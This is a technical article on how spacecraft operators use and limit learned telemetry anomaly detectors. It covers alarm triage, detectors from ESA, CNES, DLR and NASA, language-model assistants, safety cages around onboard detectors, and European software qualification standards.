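Updating a fault detector this way would be harder because no weather archive can supply its labels. Operators would have to decide which windows of telemetry were healthy, and a mistake could train the model to treat a developing fault as normal. They would also need to set a new threshold and decide how much of the detector to requalify. Running the old and new models side by side on the same telemetry would show how their alarms differ before the new one took over. If the satellite keeps the old model in memory, operators can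 switch back to it without waiting for another upload.

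## How operators on the ground use and triage alarms

When a satellite comes into contact with a ground station, operators first look at its event reports, the messages that on-board checks have generated since the last contact. According to ESA, these reports are the first warning of a problem, but some spacecraft send so many that operators struggle to keep track of them. A learned detector on the ground adds more alarms, and operators have to decide which ones are worth investigating.

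### From ground contact to anomaly report

The French space agency, CNES, has two conventional layers of monitoring on the ground, as Fuertes, Picart and colleagues explain in *Improving Spacecraft Health Monitoring with Automatic Anomaly Detection Techniques* (2016). Limit checks run on critical channels whenever new telemetry arrives. Each alarm is yellow or red, depending on how serious the problem is and how soon engineers must respond. Once a month, engineers also review the daily minimum, mean and maximum of other channels. A learned detector fits between these layers because it can examine hundreds of channels every day without a separate rule for each fault.

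Suppose a detector flags the motor current of a reaction wheel after an overnight contact. The engineer on duty first looks for related alarms. Friction in a wheel also heats it, so a temperature alarm from the same wheel belongs to the same case and makes a real fault more likely. ESA's Dependency Finder (Santos, 2020) helps with this step by searching for channels that vary together in ways chance would not explain. The Mars Express flight control team validated a prototype of the tool.

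The engineer then checks the command plan, because a high current may be normal if the satellite was turning at the time. *Enhanced Telemetry Monitoring with Novelty Detection* (Martínez Heras and Donati, 2014) describes a way to use ESA's novelty detector for such checks. Engineers give it only recent data for comparison, so it lists every channel that behaved differently after a manoeuvre. An unexpected channel on the list may show a side effect of the manoeuvre.

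If no command explains the alarm, the engineer looks for similar cases. The monitoring tool at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) can display a label, comments and an anomaly report number next to each detection (Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues, *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations*, 2025).

Operators decide how far to escalate an alarm based on what could happen before the next contact with the satellite. If a reaction wheel draws slightly too much current, the alarm can wait for a specialist in working hours, but a draining battery justifies waking the on-call engineer. If a written procedure covers the fault, operators follow it. Otherwise they work out a response with specialists and the manufacturer, as the Integral team did in 2021.

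Finally, the engineer records the case. ESA's operations centre uses an Anomaly Report Tracking System, and CNES engineers write an anomaly sheet. The engineer can label a false alarm as harmless so that the detector stops repeating it, but developers have found this difficult to achieve.

### ESA's daily list of unusual channels

ESA's novelty detector summarises each channel by its average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over a fixed period. For the X-ray observatory XMM-Newton, the period is 48 hours, the length of one orbit. The detector compares these numbers with those from healthy periods and uses a variant of the local outlier factor to estimate the probability that the behaviour is new. It repeats the calculation with 10, 20 and 30 neighbours and keeps the lowest probability, which reduces false alarms. Every day it checks about 2,000 XMM-Newton channels and gives engineers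 a list of those with new behaviour, sorted by probability.

Martínez Heras and Donati tested the detector on a real fault from 2009. A thermostat on one of XMM-Newton's tanks had worked normally for ten years, but in mid-May it began switching over a narrower temperature range. This kept the temperature further inside its limits than in healthy operation. The limit check raised no alarm until 13 July, when the temperature fell to 21.25 degrees. The detector, using January to March as its healthy period, found the change about two months before that alarm.

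A second test concerned increased friction in one of XMM-Newton's reaction wheels. The detector was trained on data from May 2005 and flagged the wheel's torque in May 2010. The flight control team believed that earlier detection could have prompted earlier relubrication and extended the wheel's life. However, some of the difference may have been ordinary ageing over the five years, and the test does not show when the detector would first have flagged the problem.

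The detector examines one channel at a time, so it can miss a wheel current that is normal on its own but too high for the wheel's speed. Martínez Heras and Donati report that users liked how few false alarms it raised, but they don't give a count.

### The trial of NOSTRADAMUS

CNES began testing ESA's detector in 2013 and found that it could not directly handle status channels, such as the operating mode of a unit. CNES and the French laboratory TéSA then developed the detector NOSTRADAMUS, which CNES later tried in orbit on OPS-SAT. NOSTRADAMUS calculates statistics for each time window and flags the window if those statistics fall outside the boundary it has learned around healthy behaviour.

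The developers tested the method on two faults that CNES's existing monitoring had missed. In the first, a heated line that normally cycled between 16 and 18°C began to oscillate faster without reaching 18°C. This happened about a dozen times, starting 16 days before the temperature dropped below an on-board limit and the satellite reconfigured itself. In the second, a star tracker kept restarting for several days before an engineer happened to notice during maintenance.

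The results depended heavily on window length. In one test on a channel of continuous measurements, the method flagged all eight abnormal windows with no false alarms when each window lasted 100 minutes. With 4-minute windows, it flagged only 56 of 118 abnormal windows and raised 222 false alarms.

One CNES mission then tried NOSTRADAMUS alongside its normal monitoring. The software ran once a week on a few dozen channels and marked unusual periods on a plot of each channel. The most erratic channels each produced up to one detection a week, and many were false. At that rate, 1,000 channels would produce about 140 detections a day.

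The trial revealed three further problems:

- The software only reported whether a window was inside or outside the boundary, so engineers could not tell a slight departure from an extreme one. CNES began adding an anomaly score so that they could start with the most unusual cases.
- Engineers could not see why the software had flagged a window. With a limit check, they can simply read the rule. Fuertes and colleagues proposed plotting each statistic of the flagged window against its values in the training data.
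- Adding false alarms to the training data did not always stop them from recurring. Operations that took place repeatedly but not often still looked unusual to the model.

### ATHMoS and feedback from engineers

DLR's Automated Telemetry Health Monitoring System (ATHMoS) has a more developed feedback process. It has monitored the radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X since 2022, and it checks more than 1,000 of their channels a day. A large satellite can report far more than that. Each of the two GRACE Follow-On satellites, which DLR also operates, has about 80,000 such channels.

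ATHMoS compares new telemetry with two models. One is trained on data from the past year and updated weekly, while the other is trained on data from the past month and updated daily. Each analysis window lasts 1.5 hours and overlaps its neighbours. A detection gets high priority only if neighbouring windows support it.

Engineers see a plot of the channel and a table of detections. If they mark a detection as harmless, someone has to verify the new label. The relabelled data goes into the one-month model the following night and into the one-year model the following weekend. After enough similar corrections, ATHMoS stops flagging that behaviour. Rare operations do not produce enough examples for this, a problem CNES also had. DLR is developing a separate step that would compare each new detection with earlier corrections and suppress close matches. This could remove many false alarms, but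 it could also hide a fault that resembles a past manoeuvre.

Many of ATHMoS's false alarms came from the way it processed data. Its original smoothing method distorted the beginning and end of each period it analysed, which made regular signals such as the satellite's position look abnormal. A different filter almost eliminated these alarms. Counters needed their own statistics, and so did quantities such as fuel consumption, which should only rise but fluctuate slightly because of sensor noise. Status channels often change too rarely for a 1.5-hour window, so DLR plans to use 24-hour windows for them.

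Helmsauer and colleagues report that ATHMoS found all relevant anomalies in the period they analysed. They do not say how many anomalies there were or how they searched for missed ones, so the report is weak evidence of high recall. Their detailed account of false alarms is more useful to other control centres.

### NASA's Inductive Monitoring System

The Inductive Monitoring System (IMS) monitors several channels together. Engineers choose a group of related measurements, such as pressures, valve positions and temperatures, and the software clusters the combinations of values recorded during healthy operation. Flight controllers see how far the current combination is from the nearest cluster, with zero meaning normal, and how much each channel contributes to that distance. Unlike ESA's detector, IMS can therefore detect when the normal relation between channels breaks down.

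According to SpaceNews, researchers tested IMS on several months of archived gyroscope data from the International Space Station, where it gave early warning of problems. NASA Spinoff's *Inductive System Monitors Tasks* (2008) reports that IMS was helping to analyse data from both the station and the space shuttle. A real-time version called AMISS later passed acceptance tests for the station's flight control room, and NASA certified 15 more applications for the controllers responsible for temperature and attitude. NASA separately reports that Boeing's thermal engineers asked for the software after a flight controller demonstrated it. These accounts show that controllers wanted the tool, but they don't give the number of faults it caught or missed in daily use.

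Martínez Heras and Donati criticise IMS for depending on how engineers group the channels, because it cannot detect a broken relation between channels in different groups. They also say that it needs a lot of tuning and that controllers cannot easily tell what distance should worry them. They were presenting a competing method, but CNES's engineers also had trouble interpreting the results of their own detector.

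It is unclear whether all four systems are still in use. ESA states that flight control engineers check the novelty detector's results every day, but the statement is undated. *Applying ML to Satellite Ground Segment Operations* (2023) describes NOSTRADAMUS as in use at CNES and producing a daily anomaly score.

| System | Coverage | What operators see | Latest dated evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
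| ESA novelty detector | About 2,000 channels on XMM-Newton | Daily list sorted by probability | 2014 |
| NOSTRADAMUS | A few dozen channels in its first trial | Flagged periods on a plot, later a daily score | 2023 |
| ATHMoS | More than 1,000 channels for two missions | Plot and table with labels and comments | May 2025 |
| IMS and AMISS | Groups of channels chosen by engineers | Distance from normal | 2008 |

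### What operators ask of a detector

While preparing ESA's benchmark, operators and machine learning engineers drew up nine requirements for detectors. The table follows the version that Kotowski and colleagues published in 2025.

| Requirement | Requested by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give a yes-or-no alarm | Operators | They need a clear line between what to investigate and what to leave |
| Model relations between channels | Both | Many anomalies are visible only in several channels together |
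| Work on data as it arrives | Machine learning engineers | A detector in service has no future readings to use |
| List the affected channels | Operators | This saves searching through thousands of channels and increases trust |
| Learn from known anomalies | Both | Some types of anomaly recur |
| Use telecommands and other context | Both | These can help explain changes in the monitored channels |
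| Remember rare nominal events | Both | A harmless event should not keep raising alarms |
| Handle irregular sampling | Machine learning engineers | Resampling can cause false detections |
| Run on one powerful PC | Both | Control rooms rarely have larger computers, and local processing protects the data |

The first two of the nine requirements were mandatory, and a later version made the third mandatory too. Kotowski and colleagues knew of no algorithm that met all nine.

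ESA's operators asked for yes-or-no alarms because they could not rely on an abstract score, while CNES's engineers had yes-or-no results and wanted a score. The two requests are compatible because a system can use a threshold to select which detections reach the operators, then rank them by score.

All the ESA operators gave top priority to avoiding false alarms, because false alarms waste time and erode trust. An alarm that covers only part of an anomaly is still useful, since it leads engineers to a real problem whose full extent they can work out themselves. The operators' next priorities were, in order, identifying the affected channels correctly, avoiding repeated alarms for the same anomaly, and precise timing.

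Operators accept one false alarm for each new type of rare nominal event, because even an expert may need more information to recognise it as harmless. Kotowski and colleagues sorted the 613 rare nominal events of the benchmark's second mission, together with its anomalies, into 32 classes. A detector that learned each harmless type after one correction would therefore raise at most 32 false alarms for these events.

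### Alarm fatigue, over-reliance and loss of skill

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alarms after many have been false. The evidence from spacecraft control rooms consists mainly of engineers' accounts, such as those from ESA and CNES. Conventional monitoring has this problem too. Martínez Heras and Donati give the example of a receiver channel that leaves its limits at the start and end of every ground contact, triggering alarms that operators expect but that can distract them from a real one. No published study seems to have measured how spacecraft controllers' reactions change as false alarms accumulate.

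Operators can also make the opposite mistake of relying too much on alarms and taking their absence as proof that the satellite is healthy. Limit checks missed faults that were used to test the ESA and CNES detectors. XMM-Newton's thermostat misbehaved for two months before anyone noticed, CNES's heated line for 16 days and its star tracker for several days. In 2010, engineers on ESA's Venus Express mission spotted growing friction in a reaction wheel, although it had triggered no alarm, because they watched the wheels closely anyway. Someone who knows a unit well can therefore catch a fault that automatic checks miss. The other teams were not necessarily complacent, since nobody can inspect thousands of channels every day.

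A learned detector may also raise no alarm because it did not analyse the data. ATHMoS removes time windows affected by gaps in the telemetry, and NOSTRADAMUS discards windows that do not contain the expected number of readings. A fault that disrupts the telemetry could therefore fall in a skipped window. The display should mark these windows as unchecked so that operators do not mistake them for healthy ones.

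The risk to diagnostic skill is more speculative. Engineers learn how a satellite normally behaves partly by investigating alarms, including harmless ones, and a tool that filters those out gives them less practice. The Integral team needed a detailed understanding of its spacecraft in 2021, when the usual safe mode no longer worked. But engineers can also learn from detection tools, and Santos lists training among the uses of the Dependency Finder. Control centres could test for loss of skill by replaying recorded faults in rehearsals, switching the detector off for some teams, and comparing how quickly and accurately each team finds the cause.

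### Large constellations

A team can learn the peculiarities of one satellite, but doing this for hundreds is impractical. Poole (2021), in *Shifting Satellite Control Paradigms*, argues that operating costs will escalate as constellations grow if people keep commanding each satellite. Kratos' *Autonomy On Orbit* describes the alternative in terms of "fan out", the number of autonomous systems that one person can supervise. SatNews (2026) quotes Ian Canning, the chief executive of Eutelsat Network Solutions, on a plan to go from "50-plus operators down to five". This is a company's statement about staffing and does not show whether a smaller team finds faults as reliably.

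The number of false alarms determines whether a small team can cope. If each of 1,000 satellites raises one alarm a week and each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, the investigations take about 71 hours of work a day, or nine eight-hour shifts. If each satellite raises one alarm a month, they take about two shifts a day.

Operators of constellations can also compare identical satellites, which operators of single missions cannot do. If one reaction wheel draws more current than the same wheel on the other satellites at the same speed, the fault is probably in that wheel. If the current rises on every satellite at once, a shared cause such as a software update is more likely, and operators can treat hundreds of alarms as one case.

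Halliwell (2026), an investor and former technology chief of the satellite operator SES, argues for much more automation in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*. Halliwell expects operators to move from commanding individual satellites to supervising a fleet managed by AI. They would still review anomalies, so this approach also depends on sending them the right ones.

Bellomi, Guzzo and Zuccoli (2026), in *Embedding Machine-Learned Anomaly Detection into Relevance-Driven Mission Operations Workflows*, argue that anomaly scores alone are not enough. In their view, the burden on operators of a growing fleet comes from interpreting weak signals, connecting them with current operations and deciding whether to act, rather than from how often anomalies occur. Their system, Mercury, does not show operators the scores directly, but uses fixed rules to combine each score with the satellite's state, operating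 mode and scheduled activities, and passes on only events likely to affect operations. Operators receive these events in order of priority, with background information and recommended commands, and decide what to do.

This design addresses the complaints of the ESA and CNES engineers, but someone has to write the relevance rules, and those rules can have the same blind spots as limit checks. For example, a rule that hid all unusual behaviour around scheduled operations could have hidden the anomaly in ESA's benchmark that came just before a similar commanded event. Bellomi and colleagues, who work for the companies behind the system, report fewer false escalations and shorter investigations in representative small-satellite scenarios, but their summary gives no figures.

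### Language models as assistants

During triage, operators may have to search hundreds of pages of design reports and procedures. A language model can help by retrieving relevant passages and writing an answer based on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (Belo, Guimarães and Soares, 2026) tested this with 60 questions about ESA mission designs. The test used Llama 3 8B, an older open model small enough for a control centre to run on its own computers.

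| Information given to the model | Correct answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 3 of 60 | 95% |
| The correct passage and four random ones | 56 of 60 | 7% |

With only 60 questions, the true error rate in the second case could plausibly be from 3 to 16 percent. The test also leaves out search errors, because the model always received the correct passage. In service, the search might return a passage about the wrong unit, which would raise the error rate.

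In three of the four wrong answers, the passage did not name the mission and the model failed to recognise which one it described. For example, one passage gave the total area of the Athena X-ray observatory's solar arrays as 30 square metres without naming the spacecraft, and the model replied that the text did not mention Athena. In the fourth, the model named the organisations that had requested and funded a study instead of those that had supported it.

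When the model refuses to answer, the operator loses time, but refusing is safer than guessing. If a passage doesn't name its satellite, a model that guesses might give the operator a procedure meant for a different one. Belo and colleagues suggest labelling each passage with details such as the mission and equipment, which would reduce both unnecessary refusals and wrong procedures.

Other projects use language models for work closer to diagnosis. *Automating the Deep Space Network Data Systems* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on problem reports from NASA's network of deep-space antennas. The model classifies anomalies in that network, not in satellites, and runs on JPL's own servers to protect the data. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* describes a system for spacecraft power in which operators ask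 in ordinary language about the satellite's condition during a given period, and the language model runs the detection software for them. Operators do not need to write code, but they must still know the satellite well enough to recognise a wrong answer.

*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) tests whether language models can choose a response to an anomaly. Three models each answered ten invented scenarios six times, for a total of 180 answers. Each scenario had a numerical description and a fixed list of options. The repetitions show how consistent the models are, but ten scenarios are too few to estimate how often they would be wrong about real faults. The task is also easier than real triage because the correct response is on the list. A more realistic test would give a model the alarm, the telemetry and the full set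 of procedures from a past fault, and measure how often it blamed the wrong unit or recommended the wrong procedure.

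## How much authority a detector gets and what limits it

Operators can allow a detector to do anything from recording its scores to changing the satellite's configuration. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) uses three levels of autonomy from European aviation: AI that assists people, collaborates with them, or acts largely on its own. Fault detection needs finer levels, because an alarm that switches off a unit is much less risky than one that uses up fuel.

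### Five steps of authority

| What the detector may do | Cost of a missed fault | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a late alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log its scores | None, as nobody relies on it | A little storage | None |
| Alert a person | The fault waits for a limit check or routine review | An operator's time | Less time for diagnosis |
| Recommend an action | The fault waits for a limit check or routine review | An operator may approve a harmful action | The advice may no longer fit the situation |
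| Trigger a reversible action, such as switching off a wheel | The fault waits for a limit check | Lost observations until operators undo the action | Conventional software may already have responded |
| Trigger an irreversible action, such as opening a one-time valve | The fault waits for a limit check | Permanent loss of fuel or equipment | The same permanent loss, possibly with no benefit |

As long as the conventional checks stay in place, a fault the detector misses leaves the satellite about as well off as it would have been without the detector. But the harm a false alarm can do rises sharply as the detector gets more authority.

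The exception is complacency, the over-reliance on alarms described earlier, which makes a missed fault more harmful than before. In *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics*, Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues (2025) address this as part of a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Their AI monitor runs on the ground beside rule-based checks and manual review. They argue that its possible actions are bounded and that adding it reduces the overall risk. Complacency threatens the second claim, and in September 2025 they were still working on a rebuttal to one of the human-factors objections.

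Whitney and Melville, whose satellite policy made poor choices in ground tests, propose six phases for testing a model and giving it authority. In the first four, engineers test the model in simulation, examine its behaviour, and run it on ground and then flight hardware without letting it send commands. People approve each recommendation in the fifth phase and approve types of action in advance in the sixth. Whitney and Melville have demonstrated only the first four phases.

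*Orbit-AWARE* (2026) proposes an onboard AI agent with limited authority over irreversible actions, for satellites that choose which observations to keep. If the selection becomes unreliable, reversible safeguards first preserve the data while the agent investigates and proposes a response. Fixed policies determine whether the satellite may discard data or activate a new model. For a suspect reaction wheel, a similar reversible safeguard might be to reduce its load while leaving it running.

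### A failure analysis of a wheel detector

Before a detector can control anything, engineers need to know how it could fail. A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part of a system could fail and how each failure would affect the rest. The ECSS handbook recommends treating the learned model as a black box, so engineers can start the analysis before the model is trained. The handbook's main failure categories are a function that does not run, runs incorrectly or runs at the wrong time, and bad inputs or outputs.

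The table applies these categories to an invented detector that may switch off any of a satellite's four reaction wheels. The satellite needs three.

| Failure mode | Example | Effect | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not performed | The program stops | No early alarms | A regular "alive" signal, and unchanged limit checks |
| Performed wrongly: false alarm | A new manoeuvre looks like a fault | The satellite loses a healthy wheel | Independent test of the wheel |
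| Performed wrongly: missed fault | Retraining has made slow wear look normal | Wear continues until a limit check trips | Unchanged limit checks |
| Wrong timing | The alarm comes after conventional software has acted | The satellite responds twice to one fault | Alarms that expire, and a shared lock on recovery |
| Wrong amount of input | A gap leaves 30 of 36 readings | The score means little | Mark the window as unchecked |
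| Wrong input value | A failed sensor reports 1,250 rpm instead of 2,750 | The detector blames the bearing | Independent test of the wheel |
| Input out of range | The wheel runs faster than in any training data | The score is unreliable | Range check |
| Wrong data type | Software reads a signed 16-bit number as unsigned, turning −1,250 rpm into 64,286 | Several wheels look faulty at once | Range check, and a cap on switches |

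ECSS grades the effects of failures from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor or negligible) and advises engineers to consider protection against anything graded 1 or 2. One false alarm would use up the satellite's spare wheel, which is probably grade 3 or 4. A second would leave it one wheel short, and if safe mode then failed, the mission would be lost, which is grade 2. Unrelated false alarms on two wheels should rarely coincide, but a data-type error can affect every wheel at once. The satellite therefore needs a cap on automatic switches even if the detector has a very low false-alarm rate.

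### How a safety cage works

A safety cage is a set of rules meant to block every path to a catastrophic state. Each rule protects a safety invariant, a condition under which the catastrophe can still be avoided. For the wheel detector, the invariant could be that at least three healthy wheels remain in service. With exactly three left, the satellite is in a warning state, because the invariant still holds but one more mistake would break it.

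The cage can inhibit a change, for example by blocking a command to switch off another wheel, or force one, such as entering safe mode. It must intervene early enough to keep the satellite within its limits. For example, suppose a satellite must not rotate faster than 20 degrees per second. If its rotation rate can rise by 1 degree per second every second and the cage needs 2 seconds to respond, the cage has to act when the rate reaches 18 degrees per second.

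*Glass Box at Orbit* (2026), a proposal for small satellites, points out that conventional FDIR responds to hardware conditions after they occur and does not intercept an AI's command before the satellite carries it out. A cage therefore needs a gate between the detector and the recovery software. For anomaly detection, ECSS recommends running the cage synchronously with the model by default.

ECSS describes several components that engineers can combine, including a distribution check, which flags inputs that differ from the training data. Real faults also produce unfamiliar data, so a check that rejected every unusual combination of wheel speed and current would block alarms for real faults. The check should instead look at conditions that a wheel fault does not change, such as the commanded operating mode or the season. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for this check, since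 *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI for mission-critical engineering, notes that uncertainty estimates become less reliable when the data shift.

Voting compares the outputs of several algorithms, and a referee decides which one takes priority. In one of ECSS's examples, a Moon lander measures its distance from the surface with both a learned model and a conventional algorithm. The conventional algorithm's vote counts for more as the lander descends, because mistakes become more dangerous. In another example, a spacecraft is approaching a target in orbit. A Kalman filter, a conventional method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, sets bounds on the distance. If the learned model's estimate falls outside them, FDIR can fall back on the sensors alone or steer the spacecraft away.

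The cage can also hand control to a conventional backup. *GURU* traces this idea to the Simplex architecture of 2001, in which a decision module switches to simpler, verified software when the system approaches its safe limits. A person can also have a veto, but this works only if the satellite can wait for the next contact.

### A cage for the wheel detector

In this design, the existing limit checks keep running in parallel. They read the sensors directly and can replace a wheel or start safe mode without the detector's agreement. The detector can switch off a wheel only after its alarm passes these checks:

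1. The score has crossed the threshold three times in a row. In the current edition of its operability standard, ECSS (2025) forbids FDIR from reacting to a single sample of a parameter.
2. The data are complete and within range, and the training data covered the wheel's operating mode.
3. An independent measurement confirms that the wheel has too much friction.
4. All four wheels are in service, and the other three can absorb the suspect wheel's momentum.
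5. The detector has not already switched off a wheel since operators last reset it.

If any check fails, the cage blocks the command and reports the alarm to the ground. The report includes the inputs and outputs of both the detector and the cage so engineers can investigate.

#### The independent test

To tell a sticking bearing from a failed speed sensor or a biased current sensor, the software cuts power to the wheel's motor for a short time t and holds the other wheels at constant speed. Friction slows the wheel, and the satellite begins to turn. Its rotation rate changes by

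Δω = Tt / I

where T is the friction torque and I is the satellite's moment of inertia. Suppose I is 500 kg m², a healthy bearing has a friction torque of 0.002 N m, and a sticking one has 0.01 N m. After ten seconds, the satellite turns at 0.002 degrees per second if the bearing is healthy and 0.011 if it is sticking. A sufficiently accurate gyroscope can detect the difference without using the wheel's own sensors. The satellite drifts by less than 0.06 degrees during the test.

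The gyroscope should not be the one that the attitude controller relies on. ECSS requires failure detection to be independent of normal control, for example by using different sensors. The Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi broke up in March 2016 after its attitude software wrongly calculated that it was rotating. According to JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), an error of 21.7 degrees per hour remained in the software's correction for gyroscope drift, and the reaction wheels set the satellite turning as they tried to cancel the supposed rotation. Hitomi had Sun sensors, but the software judged the satellite's attitude from its own estimate. The Register (2016) reports that the designers left out the Sun-sensor data because the sensors' narrow field of view might cause false positives.

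#### The cap and the fallback

With a cap of one switch, an error affecting all four wheels can remove only one of them. Conventional recovery uses similar limits. In an example from Airbus' *AOCS/GNC Autonomy & FDIR* (2019), the satellite first restarts with the same equipment, then changes to a second computer and set of equipment, and then enters safe mode. ECSS also prohibits endless switching between a main unit and its backup, and local automatic switching to a unit suspected of having failed.

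The momentum check prevents the switch itself from making the satellite rotate. A wheel with a moment of inertia of 0.01 kg m² holds about 2.9 N m s of angular momentum at 2,750 rpm. If the other wheels could not absorb this, the satellite would turn at about 0.33 degrees per second.

Safe mode remains the fallback if pointing fails, but engineers must test it too. When Hitomi's software switched to its thrusters, it used the wrong control parameters, and JAXA estimates that the thrusters made the satellite spin faster. Its solar arrays probably broke off at their bases.

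Running old and new checks together conflicts with the operability standard, under which a single failure should trigger a single surveillance function. A sticking bearing, for example, could trip both the detector and the current limit. A shared lock can reduce the problem: whichever check responds first starts the recovery, and the other only reports. The lock should not delay safe mode. Operators must also be able to disable the detector by telecommand, and in normal operation it must stay disabled until they enable it again.

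### Testing the design

| Situation | What the cage does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A bearing sticks, but the current stays within limits | Confirms the friction and allows the switch | The satellite replaces the wheel early |
| A speed or current sensor fails | Finds normal friction and blocks the switch | The healthy wheel stays in service |
| A data-type error makes all wheels look faulty | Rejects the values, with the cap as a further barrier | The satellite loses at most one wheel |
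| A second wheel fails after an automatic switch | Blocks the detector | Limit checks, safe mode or operators must respond |
| The detector misses a sticking bearing | Nothing, because there is no command to check | A limit check may find the fault later |
| The detector misses a fault that stays within limits | Nothing | Operators may find it, or the wheel may fail |

The design prevents the mistake described earlier, in which a failed speed sensor led the satellite to switch off a healthy wheel. But a safeguard applied only to the detector's commands cannot catch faults that the detector misses. If engineers removed the limit checks because the detector seemed better, those faults could continue until the wheel failed.

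Each extra check also blocks some correct alarms. Suppose the detector finds 80 of 100 faults early and raises 20 false alarms a year. Three independent checks each pass 90 percent of correct alarms and 10 percent of false ones. The satellite then responds early to about 58 faults (80 × 0.9³) and makes one false switch about every 50 years. If engineers tighten the checks so that each passes only 70 percent of correct alarms, early responses fall by more than half, to about 27. The satellite gains little safety in return, because false switches were already very rare.

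In *Safety Cages for Reliable Machine Learning*, Grens (2026) found a better trade-off with a model that analyses light from distant planets, where a cage greatly reduced the prediction error by rejecting a small share of the outputs. Scientists can leave out an unreliable spectrum, but a rejected window of wheel telemetry may be the one that contains the fault. The cage should therefore still send blocked alarms to the operators.

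For slow bearing wear, operators usually have time to run the friction test themselves, so an alert may be enough.

### Can one learned model check another?

ECSS advises designers, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML." Another learned model in the safety cage around the detector could add new failure modes and would be harder to qualify than conventional software. It could also fail for the same reason as the detector. For example, if both models were trained on telemetry containing the same unnoticed fault, both may treat that fault as normal.

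A simple model from reliability engineering shows how much this matters. If each detector misses a share p of faults, and a share β of those misses has a common cause, both miss approximately

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If two detectors each miss 10 percent of faults and their misses have no common cause, together they miss 1 percent. If half of each detector's misses have a cause shared with the other, together they miss 5.25 percent. The second detector still helps, but much less than it would if the misses were independent.

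Several learned monitors may be better than one because they can fail in different ways. Grens found that no single warning sign covered every kind of model failure, and combined measures of uncertainty, unfamiliar inputs and the influence of training examples. *GURU* describes design diversity as the established defence in nuclear control systems against software faults that identical copies share. For a wheel, engineers could combine a forecasting model with a distance-based detector and train them on different periods or channels. If they changed only the type of network, both models would still be exposed to any errors in their shared data.

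A sensible division is to let diverse learned monitors add alerts, while conventional rules and independent sensors determine whether the satellite may act. A second model then improves the chance of finding a fault without being the only protection against the first model's errors. ECSS expects better verification methods to eventually let some learned functions operate without cages.

### Onboard supervisors in practice

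In 2026, the UK space industry partners Craft Prospect and GMV presented an ESA-funded demonstrator designed for OPS-SAT VOLT, an upcoming mission to test optical and quantum communications. It uses a transformer to detect anomalies and a reinforcement-learning planner to schedule the satellite's activities. A conventional, verifiable supervisor checks the planner's proposals on board in real time. Because its stated role is to check plans, the supervisor does not by itself protect against the detector missing a fault or raising a false alarm.

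In the US STARS programme, operators choose a trained controller and set the safety limits it must stay within. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) explains that operators can also override the controller with scripted commands if it performs unacceptably.

The German satellite InnoCube has used a safety cage in orbit, though the cage limits a learned attitude controller rather than a fault detector. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) followed ECSS's handbook and began with a failure analysis, which identified rotation faster than 20 degrees per second as a main danger because it could strain the antennas, disrupt communication and reduce solar power. The cage limits wheel speed, torque and the length of each experiment. A separate module compares the telemetry with these limits and switches off the controller if the satellite exceeds one.

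The team later relaxed some of the limits, raising one wheel's maximum speed from 500 to 700 rpm. Based on the published moments of inertia, spinning this wheel up from rest could turn a stationary satellite at about 17 degrees per second under the old limit and 24 under the new one. The wheel limit alone therefore no longer guarantees safe rotation, so the separate check on measured rotation is essential.

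Djebko and colleagues also retrained the controller to work within the cage. The original version was trained without a rotation limit and could have triggered a shutdown during large turns. The new training penalised rotation above 10 degrees per second, half the cage's limit, which makes interventions less likely without loosening the cage. The controller completed the seven repeated manoeuvres described earlier, so those runs did not test how the cage handles a dangerous command.

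After a violation, InnoCube stops commanding its actuators and waits for operators to reset it. It can do this safely because it has solar panels on all four long sides and generates enough power even while tumbling. A satellite whose panels must face the Sun would need a fallback that can still control its attitude.

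## What it takes to verify and qualify a detector

No authority certifies that a satellite's fault-detection software works, whereas an aviation authority must approve an airliner's design, including the software, and issue a type certificate before the airliner can carry passengers. Governments license satellite launches and radio frequencies, but the customer, usually a space agency or a commercial operator, decides whether to accept the software, using the standards in the contract. The supplier has to verify the software (show that it meets its requirements), validate it (show that it does the job its users need) and qualify it (formally demonstrate that the design is fit for the mission).

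The contract can refer to few standards for machine learning. ECSS warns in its machine learning handbook that its software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms, and that projects cannot use them to verify machine learning for critical applications. When the handbook came out in November 2024, no space agency had a finished standard for qualifying AI, so each project had to define its own.

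### The European software standards

Two European standards, both revised on 30 April 2025, govern satellite software. One covers engineering, including design and testing, and its latest revision is ECSS-E-ST-40C Rev.1 (ECSS, 2025). The other, ECSS-Q-ST-80C Rev.2, *Software product assurance* (ECSS, 2025), requires the supplier to show that it followed an agreed process and that the software meets its quality targets. The supplier presents this evidence at a series of reviews, ending with those for acceptance and readiness for operations.

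A learned detector fits badly into this sequence. According to ESA's *PASSIONS Executive Summary Report*, machine learning developers repeatedly train, evaluate and adjust a model, which conflicts with the way the ECSS standards organise software development. Customers also normally accept flight software before launch, but a detector may need months of flight telemetry, as ESA's benchmark showed. Engineers must therefore train the pre-launch version on data from a simulator, ground tests or another satellite, and will probably replace it later.

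The amount of work depends on the software's criticality category. ECSS first grades a function by the worst effect of its failure, from I (catastrophic) to IV (minor). It then assigns the category based on that grade and on whether there is a compensating provision, meaning hardware, other software or an operating procedure that prevents the failure from having its full effect.

| Worst effect if the function fails | Software with no compensating provision | Software with a compensating provision | Software that is the compensating provision |
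|---|---|---|---|
| I, catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B | A |
| II, critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C | B |
| III, major damage to the mission | C | D | C |
| IV, minor | D | – | – |

The category determines which requirements apply, and category D has the fewest. No category sets a maximum share of faults that a detector may miss.

### When a detector becomes category A

The handbook covers categories B, C and D but excludes A. Even for the categories it covers, it offers guidance without binding requirements.

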